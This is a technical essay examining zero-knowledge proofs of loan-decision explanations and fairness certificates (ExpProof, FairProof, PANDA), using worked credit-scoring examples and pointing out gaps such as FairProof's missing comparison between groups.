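| Adjust the settings for each applicant | Impossible if it fixed them beforehand |
| Choose the method and settings that apply to everyone | Still possible before the first application |
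| Choose among equally accurate models | Still possible before the commitment |
| Choose the reference data | Irrelevant, because LIME needs none |

ExpProof therefore stops outright cheating, but Bordt and colleagues' argument mainly concerns choices that a provider can make openly. They even consider an examiner who can read the source code and inspect the model and training data. The examiner can rule out a manipulated algorithm but still can't tell which of two plausible explanations is correct. On this point, ExpProof gives an applicant roughly the same assurance as such a code review, without revealing the model, so the objection applies to it too.

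Having to choose one setting for all applicants still restricts a bank. Suppose it has ten reasonable settings, each of which leaves postcode out of the explanation for 10% of applicants. If the bank could pick a setting for each applicant, and the omissions were independent across settings, it could avoid mentioning postcode to about 65% of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With one setting for everyone, it can do so for only 10%. In practice, the settings would tend to omit postcode for the same applicants, so the difference would be smaller. But the bank can try its settings on past applicants and commit to the one that mentions postcode least.

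Yadav and colleagues would also allow a provider to commit to its explanation settings instead of publishing them. An applicant would then know that everyone gets the same settings, but she couldn't judge whether they are sensible. Public settings seem clearly better, since they reveal little about the model.

### Two correct explanations of one refusal

Even sensible settings can disagree about the main reason for a decision. Suppose that a bank's model approves everyone with a debt below 1 and refuses everyone with a debt above 3. In between, it approves people with an income of 4 or more. An applicant has a debt of 2 and an income just under 4, so the model refuses her. LIME draws points evenly from a box around her, weights them equally and applies no penalty. With many points, it gives these results:

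| Reach of the box in each direction | Income coefficient | Debt coefficient | Top feature | Agreement with the model inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0 | Income | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 0.19 | −0.28 | Debt | about 90% |

In the small box, every point has a debt between 1 and 3, so only income affects the decision. In the large box, half the points have a debt so low or so high that debt alone determines the decision. The top feature changes from income to debt when the box extends about 1.6 in each direction.

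ExpProof could prove either explanation, and neither is wrong. The small box is more useful as advice to this applicant, who needs only slightly more income to get the loan. The large box shows more about how the bank treats people in her part of the market. If the model used postcode the way it uses debt here, a bank that wanted to hide this would prefer the small box.

In ExpProof, the spread of the samples and the kernel width together determine how large a neighbourhood LIME describes. The proof shows that the bank used the published values, but not that these were good values. The same is true of the number of samples and of K, the number of features the bank reports. With K = 1, the explanation from the large box would mention only debt, although the income coefficient is two-thirds as large as the debt coefficient.

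A regulator could prescribe the settings. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found principled ways to choose LIME's kernel width, and that tests can exclude plainly unreasonable methods, but they think too many plausible options remain. Prescribing the settings would take the choice away from the party with a motive to abuse it, though it wouldn't make the resulting explanation the true one. Similarly, a company's profit depends on conventions about depreciation, and the figure is useful partly because the company can't invent its own conventions.

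### How well the explanation fits

A proven explanation can also fit the model badly. For example, a bank might use an unusual model that refuses everyone aged 30 to 40 and approves everyone else. To explain its decision about a 35-year-old, LIME might sample ages from 25 to 45. Getting older and getting younger improve her chances equally, so the best-fitting straight line is flat and the coefficient for age is zero. The bank could prove that it solved the LASSO problem correctly and truthfully report that age had no weight in the explanation, even though age alone determined the decision.

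The fidelity scores for ExpProof don't help an applicant in this position, because they are averages over 50 people from each test dataset. She can't calculate her own score either, since she doesn't see the model's answers at the sampled points. A modified circuit could prove her score to her. The existing circuit already contains the model's answers at all 300 points, so the modified one would only have to compare them with the linear model's predictions and count the matches. In the age example, the score would be about 50%, and she could tell from it that something was wrong. A test on 1,000 new points, as in the experiments, would be more convincing, but the circuit would then have to cover 1,301 predictions instead of 301.

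Yadav and colleagues name three conditions for trusting an explanation: it must be faithful, stable and reliable; it must withstand realistic attacks; and the recipient must be able to verify it while the model stays confidential. ExpProof addresses the third, and they describe it as complementary to work on the other two. They don't claim that a proof makes an explanation faithful, and they concede that a provider can train a biased model so that its correctly computed explanations look harmless. For a remedy, they refer readers to proofs of training.

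This is a reasonable division of labour, but it doesn't fully answer Bordt and colleagues. In the income and debt example, both explanations are faithful within their own boxes, and ExpProof could verify both. Even if the bank also used an honestly trained model, the three conditions wouldn't determine which explanation it should give. The remaining disagreement is about whether an explanation that depends partly on convention is worth having.

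A proven explanation may be stronger evidence against the bank than for it. LIME varies the features independently, so a feature that the model doesn't use gets a coefficient close to zero. With 300 equally weighted points and a standard deviation of 0.2, the typical random error in a coefficient is at most about 0.14. If a proven explanation gives postcode a coefficient of 0.8, the committed model almost certainly responds to postcode somewhere near this applicant, and the bank can't blame a software error. An explanation that omits postcode is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it, for the reasons above. Bordt and colleagues worry that explanations may persuade people that a decision was objective or justified when it wasn't, and the word "proof" could easily make this worse.

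### Checking explanations against each other

Applicants could also try to catch false explanations without cryptography, by pooling what the bank has told them. If the bank says a linear rule describes its model near one applicant, the rule should predict the decisions for other applicants near her. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many decisions and explanations this check requires.

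An explanation of a decision about x can be modeled as a pair (Rₓ, gₓ), where Rₓ is a region around x and gₓ is a simple classifier, such as a linear rule, that should match the secret model f within that region. The local loss is the probability that gₓ and f disagree about a random person from Rₓ. An auditor wants to estimate how many people receive an explanation whose local loss is above a limit γ. She sees a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, but can't query the model further.

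The amount of data the auditor needs depends mainly on the locality λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. She needs several people in a region to test it, and the smaller the region, the more people she has to sample to find them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the required sample size is roughly proportional to 1/λ. If the smallest region contains one person in a million, the auditor may need data on roughly a million people or more. With too little data, every auditing method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations. This is a worst-case result, so a particular bank's explanations could be easier to check. The researchers also give an auditing method that succeeds with about 1/λ samples, up to factors that depend on the desired accuracy.

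A large bank might manage a population of a million customers, but the regions that explanations cover in data with many features are usually far smaller. One theorem considers people spread over three concentric spheres in d dimensions and a model that treats the middle sphere differently from the other two. For anyone on the outer sphere, a linear explanation on a ball-shaped region either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 23 features, that limit is about one person in 31 billion.

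The spheres are artificial, but ExpProof's sampling box, which reaches 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, has much the same problem. If the 23 features of the Credit data were independent and normally distributed, fewer than one person in 10¹⁸ would fall in such a box, even around an applicant who was average on every feature. Real features are correlated, and many take only a few values, so the true share would be larger, but it would still be hard to find a second applicant in the box.

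Yadav and colleagues also object that the check puts the whole burden of proof on the customer. A single customer can't carry out the check, but a group of applicants has a better chance if the model has few features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think Anchors, a method that tries to make its regions as large as possible, can give auditable explanations for low-dimensional tables.

Pooled data, if there were enough of it, would show how well the explanations predict decisions about real people. ExpProof doesn't measure this, but it stops the bank from making an explanation up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard passing a consistency check as only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can match the model closely and still mislead in other ways. They conclude that the only way forward is an auditor with more access to the model. According to Bordt and colleagues, though, an auditor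 who can query the model freely no longer needs the explanations and would do better to test the model's decisions directly for discrimination.

### Proofs for other explanation methods

Literature searches in October 2026 found no zero-knowledge proofs for Shapley values, gradient-based saliency or counterfactual explanations, which are other common ways of explaining a decision by its features. The searches may have missed less prominent work.

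The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. The zero-knowledge systems that use it apply it to training data, so they would not show a refused applicant whether her income or her debt counted against her. *ZK-Value* is designed for marketplaces where a buyer pays for data from several suppliers, and it produces a single proof that any outsider can check. Like ExpProof, it adapts the algorithm to the proof system, because proving an existing Shapley method unchanged would be impractical. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Data Valuation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves values from a related method called Gradient Shapley.

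Jetchev and Vuille (2025) compute Shapley values for input features in models built from decision trees. They use secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. This protects the data during the calculation but doesn't give an applicant a proof to check against a published commitment.

Shapley values for features would be awkward to prove. The exact calculation considers every subset of the features, and 23 features have more than eight million subsets. A circuit could sample some of them, much as ExpProof samples points, but the provider would also have to commit to a reference dataset. For a linear model, a common version of SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. The earlier model's score is 0.5 × income − 0.25 × debt. For an applicant with an income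 of 4 and a debt of 2, if the reference averages are 5 and 1.5, income contributes −0.5 and debt −0.125. With averages of 4.2 and 1, income contributes −0.1 and debt −0.25, so debt becomes the main reason. A proof would show that the bank used the dataset it committed to, but the bank would still have chosen that dataset.

Gradient-based saliency measures how quickly the model's score changes as each feature changes. For a small neural network, a circuit could probably check the gradient with about one extra pass through the network, far less work than LIME's 301 predictions. The method is not useful for random forests because their output stays constant and then jumps as a feature changes.

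Counterfactual explanations look like the best candidates. "You would have received the loan with an income of 5" is either true or false of the committed model, and the bank could prove it with two proofs of inference, one for the applicant's actual data and one for the changed data. The objection that no explanation is uniquely correct is much weaker here, because the applicant can use a true counterfactual even if others are equally true. The bank would still decide which one to tell her. In the example, an income of 5 would bring her score up to the required 2, and so would paying off her entire debt. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data. The advice may also stop working when the bank replaces its model. In one of Bordt and colleagues' tests, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked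 for another.

A bank might also want to claim that no smaller change would have been enough. Two proofs of inference can't establish that, because the claim covers every possible applicant closer to her than the one in the example.

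## FairProof: a fairness certificate for one applicant

Yadav and colleagues presented FairProof at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, a year before ExpProof. The bank sends the applicant its decision, a number ε and a proof that anyone whose non-sensitive features lie within a distance of ε from hers would get the same decision, whatever their sex, race or other sensitive features. FairProof works for fully connected neural networks with ReLU units. It needs only the finished weights, so the bank can train its model however it likes.

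A refused applicant can also learn from a certificate which changes to her own data would not have got her the loan. If ε is 0.5, no change of less than 0.5 would have been enough.

### From fairness to robustness

Individual fairness allows two kinds of change at once, any change in the sensitive features and a small change in the others. FairProof deals with them separately. It assumes that each sensitive feature has a finite list of possible values. For each combination s of these values, the provider sets the sensitive features to s and computes ε_s, the distance from the applicant to the nearest point where the decision changes if only the other features can vary. The certificate is the smallest of these distances:

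ε = min ε_s, over all combinations s.

Each ε_s is a robustness radius, which is how far someone can alter an input before the classifier changes its answer. Researchers who study adversarial attacks already have algorithms for computing this distance, and FairProof runs one of them for every combination s.

The earlier loan model scores applicants as 0.5 × income − 0.25 × debt and approves scores of 2 or more. With a bonus of 0.3 for group B, the two distances for the applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2 are 0.89 and 0.36, so her certificate is 0.36.

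The number of runs grows quickly with the number of sensitive features. One yes/no feature takes two runs. Two sexes, five racial categories and a yes/no entry for disability make 20 combinations, so the proof would take roughly ten times as long as it does for one yes/no feature. To treat age as sensitive, the bank would have to list every age or group ages into bands.

### How GeoCert finds the nearest boundary

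A ReLU unit is off when its input is negative and on when it is positive. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a linear function. The places where units switch divide the space of possible applicants into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides called facets. Each polytope has its own pattern of on and off units, and crossing a facet into the neighbouring polytope switches exactly one unit.

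A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show this. Let the bank compute

score = 12 × income + 4 × savings − 9 × ReLU(income − 2)

and approve scores of 28 or more, with both features measured in standard deviations from the average. Each unit of income adds 12 points up to an income of 2, but only 3 points beyond that. The line income = 2 therefore separates two polytopes. The decision boundary, where the score is exactly 28, bends at this line. To the left of it, the boundary is 3 × income + savings = 7, and to the right it is 3 × income + 4 × savings = 10. The average applicant has 0 for both features, and the model refuses her.

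Measuring her distance to every piece of the boundary would work here, but the number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units. A network with 32 of them, like the one in the ExpProof experiments, has about 4.3 billion conceivable on/off patterns, although usually only some of them occur. FairProof therefore uses GeoCert, an algorithm that Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis published in 2019. It starts at the applicant and works outwards:

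1. Find the polytope that contains the applicant and measure her distance to each of its facets, including any piece of the decision boundary.
2. Go to the nearest facet that the search has found but not yet visited.
3. If this facet is part of the decision boundary, stop and report its distance.
4. Otherwise, cross into the neighbouring polytope, measure the distances to its facets and return to step 2.

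For the average applicant, GeoCert begins in the left-hand polytope. The line income = 2 is at distance 2, and the left-hand piece of the boundary is at distance 2.24. GeoCert checks the line first, finds that it isn't part of the boundary and crosses it. On the other side, it finds the right-hand piece of the boundary. The two pieces meet at their nearest point, an income of 2 and savings of 1, so both are at distance 2.24, which GeoCert reports.

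### A lower bound that is cheaper to prove

A facet is only part of a line, or in more dimensions part of a hyperplane. To find the exact distance to a facet, GeoCert has to solve a small optimization problem, and proving that solution for every facet would be expensive. FairProof measures the distance to the whole hyperplane instead. For a hyperplane a·x = b and an applicant x\*, this is

|b − a·x\*| / ‖a‖.

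In the example, the line 3 × income + 4 × savings = 10 is 10 / √(3² + 4²) = 2 away from the average applicant. The nearest point on the line has an income of 1.2 and savings of 1.6. But the line is the decision boundary only where income is at least 2, and that part is 2.24 away. FairProof reports 2, which is safe because if everyone within 2.24 gets the same decision, so does everyone within 2.

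The result is still a lower bound, even though the shorter distances can also change the order in which the search visits facets. The straight line from the applicant to the nearest point of the true boundary is 2.24 long. Every facet that this line meets is at most 2.24 away, and FairProof's distance for it is no larger. Until the search reaches the end of the line, at least one of these facets is waiting to be visited. Since the search always picks the smallest distance, it can't stop at a distance above 2.24.

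Yadav and colleagues don't report how far the bound fell below the exact radius in their experiments. With many features the difference could be large, because a hyperplane can pass close to the applicant while the facet on it is far away.

### What the circuit checks

The provider runs the search outside the circuit and then proves that each step was correct. For every combination s, there are five kinds of check:

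1. Initial polytope. The circuit runs the committed network on the applicant's data, notes which units are on and derives the polytope's sides from the weights. Otherwise the provider could start the search somewhere far from any boundary.
2. Distances. The circuit recomputes the distance to each facet with the formula above.
3. Neighbours. The provider supplies a point inside the next polytope, such as an income of 3 and savings of 0 in the example. The circuit runs the network on this point and derives the polytope from the result. It then checks that exactly one unit has switched and that the two polytopes share the facet just visited.
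4. Boundary. The provider supplies a point on the facet, and the circuit compares the model's scores for approval and refusal at that point.
5. Order of traversal. Ordinary software would keep the waiting facets in a sorted queue, which circuits don't have. The circuit instead checks that no waiting facet is nearer than the one the search visited.

One point per facet is enough for the boundary check. The two scores are equal everywhere on a true boundary facet, so unequal scores at any point on a facet prove that the search may continue. A provider could falsely present a facet as part of the boundary by choosing a point where the scores happen to be equal, such as the one on the line income = 2 in the example. The provider would gain nothing from this, because it would only end the search early, which never gives too large a radius.

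Two more proofs complete the certificate. One shows that the reported ε is no larger than any ε_s, and the other shows that the committed model returns this decision for the applicant.

The bank can do some of this work before it takes applications, because the work doesn't depend on who applies. It can choose the points inside the polytopes and on the facets, and prove what the network computes in each polytope. It has to do this for every polytope that a search might reach. The smallest networks in the experiments have six hidden units, so they have at most 2⁶ = 64 on/off patterns, but the number can double with every extra unit.

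### The missing comparison between groups

The definition requires the same decision for two people who differ only in their sensitive features, but taking the smallest radius doesn't ensure this. Suppose the bank adds a full point to the score of everyone in group B. The applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2 belongs to group A, scores 1.5 and doesn't get the loan. A member of group B with the same income and debt scores 2.5 and does, so even an ε of zero would be incorrect. But both scores are 0.5 away from the threshold, so both radii are 0.89, and the smallest radius is therefore 0.89 too. The applicant would get the same certificate from a model that didn't use her group.

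The error comes from the step that turns fairness into robustness. The definition of fairness compares everyone nearby with the applicant as she actually is. The method instead gives the applicant and the nearby person the same sensitive features, s, so it compares members of group B with a hypothetical version of her who is also in group B. This shows that the decision is constant near her within each group, but not that the groups get the same decision.

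None of the algorithms in the paper makes this comparison. The proof of the decision covers only the applicant's real sensitive features, the five checks apply to one combination s at a time, and the final step compares radii. The appendix correctly defines soundness to mean that a provider cannot get ε accepted if anyone within distance ε of the applicant, ignoring sensitive features, would receive a different decision. But the soundness proof considers only providers that cheat in one of GeoCert's steps, and none of its five lemmas concerns the decisions for other sensitive values, so it misses the example above, in which a provider that follows every step would issue a false certificate.

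The software might include the comparison even though the paper leaves it out. The printed algorithms contain other slips. The test for a shared facet is meant to fail unless the facet belongs to both polytopes, but as printed it fails only if the facet belongs to neither. The boundary test works for two possible decisions, but for three it requires all three scores to be equal, so it would miss a boundary between approval and manual review wherever the score for refusal was lower.

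The provider could fix this by proving the model's decision on the applicant's data for every combination s and having the circuit check that all these decisions are the same. This would take little extra computation. With one yes/no feature, it requires one extra proof of inference. An applicant should insist on this check, because without it the certificate proves nothing about how the model treats her compared with someone of another sex or race.

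### What the proofs cost

Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on the same three datasets they later used for ExpProof. The sensitive feature was gender in Adult and Credit, and foreign-worker status in German Credit. All the networks were tiny, with two hidden layers; (4,2) in the table means four units in the first layer and two in the second. The figures are averages over 100 random people from the test data, measured on an Intel i9 processor without parallel computing.

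| Network | Facets visited | Online proving | Offline proving | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (2,4) | 13 | 1.17 min | 0.67 min | 0.78 s | 43.5 KB |
| Credit (2,4) | 25 | 2.08 min | 1.11 min | 2.09 s | 51.6 KB |
| Credit (4,2) | 28 | 3.52 min | 2.31 min | 3.21 s | 76.3 KB |
| Adult (8,2) | 38 | 3.94 min | 1.34 min | 2.98 s | 180.6 KB |
| Adult (4,2) | 41 | 3.94 min | 1.72 min | 4.09 s | 100.3 KB |
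| German (4,2) | 40 | 4.90 min | 3.61 min | 4.58 s | 98.2 KB |

The paper's introduction gives the figures for the least demanding network, 1.17 minutes and 43.5 kilobytes. A blog post by the machine-learning group at the University of California, San Diego, gives two maximums, about 4 minutes and about 3 seconds, but German (4,2) exceeds both. By coincidence, ExpProof also needs 1.17 minutes for a LIME explanation, but its network has 32 hidden units instead of six.

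Proving time depends mainly on how many facets the search visits. Each facet takes 5 to 8 seconds of online proving, and the boundary check is the slowest part. The two German networks have six hidden units each, but the search visits three times as many facets in one as in the other. Proving time also varies between applicants. For Adult (8,2), online and offline proving together averaged 5.28 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3.62 minutes.

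Preparing proofs in advance helps most with German (4,2). Without it, the applicant would wait 8.51 minutes (4.90 + 3.61) instead of 4.90, which is 1.74 times as long.

These times probably leave out the commitment, because Yadav and colleagues treat implementing it as out of scope. For networks with perhaps a hundred weights, checking a commitment inside the circuit should add little time. But a bank would have to add this check to rule out model swapping.

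FairProof's circuits use Consensys' *gnark*, an open-source library that offers two proof systems, Groth16 and PLONK. Both require someone to first generate public parameters from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. FairProof's definition of soundness assumes that this step was done honestly, so the bank should not carry it out alone.

Yadav and colleagues expect the number of facets to make FairProof impractical for very large models, and they suggest certifying only the final layers. This guarantee would be much weaker because it would measure distance between the earlier layers' outputs, which might already be very different for two similar people. PANDA uses a different method to provide local guarantees for networks with millions of parameters.

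### What a certificate gives away

FairProof's zero-knowledge guarantee explicitly allows one leak to the verifier, the number of facets the search visited for each combination s. These counts give some indication of how complicated the model is near the applicant, and perhaps of whether it is more complicated for one sex than for the other. ExpProof avoids this kind of leak because its circuit always covers the same number of steps. FairProof could avoid it too by padding every search to a fixed length, but then every applicant would wait as long as the one whose search is slowest.

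The certificates themselves probably reveal much more. A competitor could send the bank three made-up applications. The two-feature model without any bonus would respond like this:

| Income | Debt | Decision | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | refuse | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1 | refuse | 0.45 |
| 4.5 | 2 | refuse | 0.45 |

Either one unit less debt or half a unit more income brings the applicant 0.45 closer to the boundary, so one unit more income has the same effect as two units less debt. The competitor can then use the first certificate to work out where the boundary lies, which reveals the bank's whole decision rule.

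A neural network has many boundary pieces, but the same attack works on each. With 22 non-sensitive features, 23 well-placed applications near one piece are enough to reconstruct it. The lower bound makes this easier because it is the exact distance to a flat hyperplane. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that someone might exploit the system in a way that exposes the weights. The bank can reduce the risk by rounding its certificates down, for example to the nearest half unit. The circuit would accept the rounded values because it only checks that ε isn't too large.

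### What radius would count as fair

Yadav and colleagues say in their conference slides that a larger ε indicates more fairness, but they don't name a value at which a model becomes fair. In their main test of the certificates, they compared networks trained with and without strong weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. They relied on earlier work which found that overfitting makes models less fair and regularization makes them fairer, and they called the two kinds of network "fair" and "unfair". These are the average certificates for 100 people:

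| Network | With weight decay ("fair") | Without ("unfair") |
|---|---|---|
| Credit (4,2) | 9.64 | 0.33 |
| Adult (4,2) | 20.26 | 0.51 |
| German (4,2) | 8.41 | 0.41 |
| Credit (8,2) | 15.35 | 0.25 |
| Adult (8,2) | 10.72 | 0.65 |
| German (8,2) | 10.42 | 0.37 |

The certificates clearly separate the two kinds of network. But the test doesn't show that the certificates detect discrimination, because nobody independently measured whether the "unfair" networks treated men and women differently.

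The large radii are suspicious. The features are measured in standard deviations, so a radius of 9.64 on the Credit data covers people who differ from the applicant by two standard deviations in each of the 22 non-sensitive features. Someone with a far better payment history and far smaller bills would get the same decision as her. On the Adult data, if each of the 13 non-sensitive features fills one column, the typical distance between two random people is √(2 × 13), or about 5.1, and at least 90% of pairs must lie within 20 of each other. Even if the bank had split the categories into 100 columns, the typical distance would be only about 14. The "fair" Adult (4,2) network therefore probably gives nearly everyone of the same sex the same answer. The paper doesn't report the networks' accuracy, so readers can't tell whether any of the "fair" ones would be useful to a lender.

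A model that refuses everyone has an infinite radius and is perfectly fair by this definition. Any model with a cutoff gives small certificates to applicants whose scores are near it. The applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 2.2 scores 1.95, and her certificate is 0.09, even if the model doesn't use her group. Her neighbour with a score of 1.5 gets 0.89 from the same model. A regulator therefore can't simply require a radius of at least 0.5 for every applicant, because a useful model would fail if anyone scored close to the cutoff.

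Reporting the decision and the radius separately for each combination s would be more informative. If the decisions agree and the radii are equal, a small ε only means that the applicant was a borderline case. If the radius is 0.89 for one group and 0.36 for the other, her group matters near the boundary. Separate reporting would reveal more about the confidential model but come closer to what the applicant wants to know.

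### Who chooses the distance measure

A radius has no meaning without a measure of distance. Yadav and colleagues say that a domain expert can provide one for each task. FairProof gives every sensitive feature a weight of 0 and every other feature a weight of 1. With these weights, the radius depends on the units of the inputs. If the bank multiplies all its inputs by 10 and divides the weights of the first layer by 10, the model makes the same decisions. But every certificate is ten times as large, so the applicant with 0.89 would get 8.9.

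Standardizing the features prevents this trick only if someone fixes the averages and standard deviations publicly, and a bank that computes them from its own data still has some influence. Standardization also increases the distance between "yes" and "no" when a characteristic is rare. They end up 2 units apart if half of all people have the characteristic, but 10 units apart if only 1% have it. The bank can then treat two otherwise identical people differently because one of them has a rare characteristic, without any effect on a certificate below 10.

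The measure also allows people who can't exist, such as someone with 1.3 children. If the nearest boundary point represents such a person, the certificate is smaller than it needs to be. This doesn't harm the applicant, but it makes a reasonable model look less fair than it is.

The bank should not choose the measure alone, for the same reason it should not choose its own LIME settings. A regulator could publish the list of features, their units and their weights, and the circuit could include them as public values. Unequal weights would add hardly any work, because the provider only has to rescale the features before measuring distances.

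### Proxies for sensitive features

A proxy is a non-sensitive feature that carries information about a sensitive one, as a postcode often does about race. Suppose the bank subtracts a full point from the score of everyone who lives in district 1, so that the model computes

0.5 × income − 0.25 × debt − district,

where district is 0 or 1. Someone with an income of 5 and no debt scores 2.5 in district 0 and gets the loan. In district 1, the same person scores 1.5 and doesn't. Both receive a certificate of 0.44, and both certificates are correct. The two people are 1 unit apart, so neither certificate covers the other person. If most members of group B live in district 1, the model puts them at a disadvantage without using their group at all.

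If the bank leaves race out of the model's inputs, the certificate can't depend on race, and FairProof only measures how far the applicant is from the cutoff. The bank could still advertise the certificate as proof that people of all races get the same decision. That would be true of people whose other features, including where they live, are nearly identical.

A regulator could add the district to the list of sensitive features. If the circuit also included the comparison between groups, it would detect that the decisions differ, and the bank couldn't get a certificate for either person. But FairProof needs a separate search for every combination of sensitive values. With 1,000 postcodes and two sexes, it would need 2,000 searches instead of two. Based on the network that took the least time in the experiments, these would take about 20 hours for one applicant.

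Lenders also have good reason to use some proxies, such as income, which differs between groups. If the regulator declared income sensitive, the model would have to make the same decision at every income. If the regulator did not, the certificate would accept a gap in approval rates that results from unequal incomes. A bound on the gap itself, such as the one FairZK proves, would at least quantify that gap.

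## PANDA: local guarantees for networks with millions of parameters

FairProof's search through polytopes works only for tiny networks, because the number of polytopes can double with each extra hidden unit. Zhong and colleagues tested FairProof on networks that recognize handwritten digits. With 20 hidden units, the offline preparation took 32 minutes, but none of the five proofs finished. Four ran for more than an hour, and one needed more than 512 gigabytes of memory. With 40 hidden units, the preparation was still running after 12 hours.

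FairProof can handle networks with roughly 100 parameters (weights and other learned numbers). A better search algorithm would help only to a limited extent, because finding the exact robustness radius of a ReLU network is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Even without cryptography, the exact solver Reluplex can take several hours on a network with 300 units.

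PANDA (Proofs of Automated Neural-network Derived Affine bounds), which Zhong and colleagues presented in 2026, builds on an algorithm called CROWN. Zhang, Weng and colleagues designed CROWN for networks too large for exact methods (*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, 2018). It computes a limit that the network's output can't exceed for any input near the applicant's. This limit may be higher than the true maximum, so PANDA doesn't guarantee an exact result.

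### One unit between two lines

For example, a ReLU unit's input z might range from −1 to 2 for people near the applicant. An exact method would treat "off" and "on" as separate cases. CROWN instead encloses ReLU between two straight lines over this range. The upper line joins the graph's endpoints, (−1, 0) and (2, 2), so it is (2/3)(z + 1). For any range from l to u with l < 0 < u, the upper line is u/(u − l) × (z − l).

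The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN uses 1 if the range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and 0 otherwise, because this leaves the smallest area between the line and ReLU. Here the slope is 1, so

z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (2/3)(z + 1) whenever −1 ≤ z ≤ 2.

The upper line is furthest off at z = 0, where it gives 2/3 instead of 0. If the range doesn't include zero, the unit can't switch and CROWN needs no approximation.

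Suppose that a bank scores applicants by the amount a they want to borrow, in standard deviations from the average:

score = 1.5 + a − 2 × ReLU(a).

The bank approves scores of 2 or more. The score peaks at 1.5, for people who ask for the average amount, so this model refuses everyone. An applicant has a = 0.5, and the bank wants to prove that everyone within 1.5 of her, from −1 to 2, gets the same refusal. It needs an upper bound on the score that is below 2. ReLU counts negatively, so CROWN replaces it with its lower line and gets

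score ≤ 1.5 + a − 2a = 1.5 − a.

At a = −1 the bound is 2.5, so CROWN can't certify the refusal, although no applicant could change it. For any radius below 1, the bound stays below 2 and CROWN can certify the refusal.

### From one unit to a whole network

In a larger network, CROWN starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. It replaces each unit with its upper line if the weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of the units' inputs, which are weighted sums of the units in the layer before. CROWN repeats the replacement until only the applicant's features are left. It then finds the maximum of the resulting expression by setting every feature with a positive coefficient to its highest permitted value and every other feature to its lowest.

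Inserting numbers only at the end gives a tighter bound. In the example, a is at most 2 and ReLU(a) is at least 0, so bounding the two terms separately would give 1.5 + 2 − 0 = 3.5. CROWN gets 2.5 because it combines the two terms as functions of a before inserting numbers.

CROWN needs the range of each unit's input before it can draw the lines for a layer, so it works forward from the first layer and makes a separate pass back to the features for each one. For m layers of n units, the work grows in proportion to m²n³. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the work by eight, while the number of possible on/off patterns is squared. CROWN took Zhang and colleagues about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units.

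### What PANDA proves

PANDA's public statement includes the commitment to the model, the model's architecture, the applicant's data, a radius ε and a limit on the outputs. For a refused applicant, the claim would be that the network's output for approval is no higher than its output for refusal, for everyone whose features each differ from hers by at most ε. This includes the applicant herself, so a proof of the claim also proves her own refusal, unless the two outputs are equal.

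The bank has to choose ε before making the proof. It can find the largest value that works by binary search, running CROWN at each step. *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021) also describes this procedure. The radius isn't directly comparable with FairProof's, because PANDA lets every feature change by up to ε at once. With 22 features, some of the people it covers are √22 × ε, or about 4.7ε, away from the applicant by FairProof's measure. A PANDA certificate of 0.1 is therefore a stronger claim than a FairProof certificate of 0.1.

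The provider runs a quantized version of CROWN outside the proof and commits to the weights and all the intermediate results. The proof then checks these results, using random tests similar to Freivalds' protocol for matrix multiplications and lookup arguments for comparisons. It checks that each line is on the correct side of the activation function without repeating the search for suitable lines. For ReLU, the upper line must meet the graph at both ends of the range, and because ReLU never bends downwards, the line can't fall below it in between. The lower line must pass through zero with a slope of 0 or 1.

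Anyone who checks a PANDA proof needs the applicant's data. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) hides the data from the model owner as well, by having the two parties run CROWN jointly through secure two-party computation. But according to Zhong and colleagues, this protocol assumes that the provider follows the rules, and outsiders can't check the result. This makes it unsuitable for a bank that might cheat.

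### Why four points are enough

The S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh bend upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. The provider has to prove that a line h stays above such a function σ over a whole interval. Testing a thousand points wouldn't rule out a violation between them. PANDA's Four-Point Relaxation Gadget uses a little calculus to solve this problem.

The difference h(z) − σ(z) reaches its minimum over the interval either at an end or at a point inside it where h and σ have the same slope. The slope of an S-shaped function increases up to z = 0 and decreases afterwards, so it can match the slope of h at most twice, once on each side of zero. If the difference is nonnegative at these points and at both ends, it is nonnegative throughout the interval.

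For tanh between −1 and 2, CROWN's upper line is about 0.816z + 0.055. The four points are:

| z | Why this point | tanh(z) | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | left end | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| −0.46 | equal slopes | −0.43 | −0.32 |
| 0.46 | equal slopes | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | right end | 0.96 | 1.69 |

The line touches tanh at two of the points and is above it at the others, so it is a valid upper bound for the whole interval.

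A point of equal slope can also fall outside the interval, where the line may be lower than σ without doing any harm. If the provider announced that it was skipping such a point, the verifier would learn something about the interval, which depends on the secret weights. Zhong and colleagues avoid this with a product. If u is the right end of the interval and p is the right-hand point of equal slope, the provider proves that

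(u − p) × (h(p) − σ(p)) ≥ 0.

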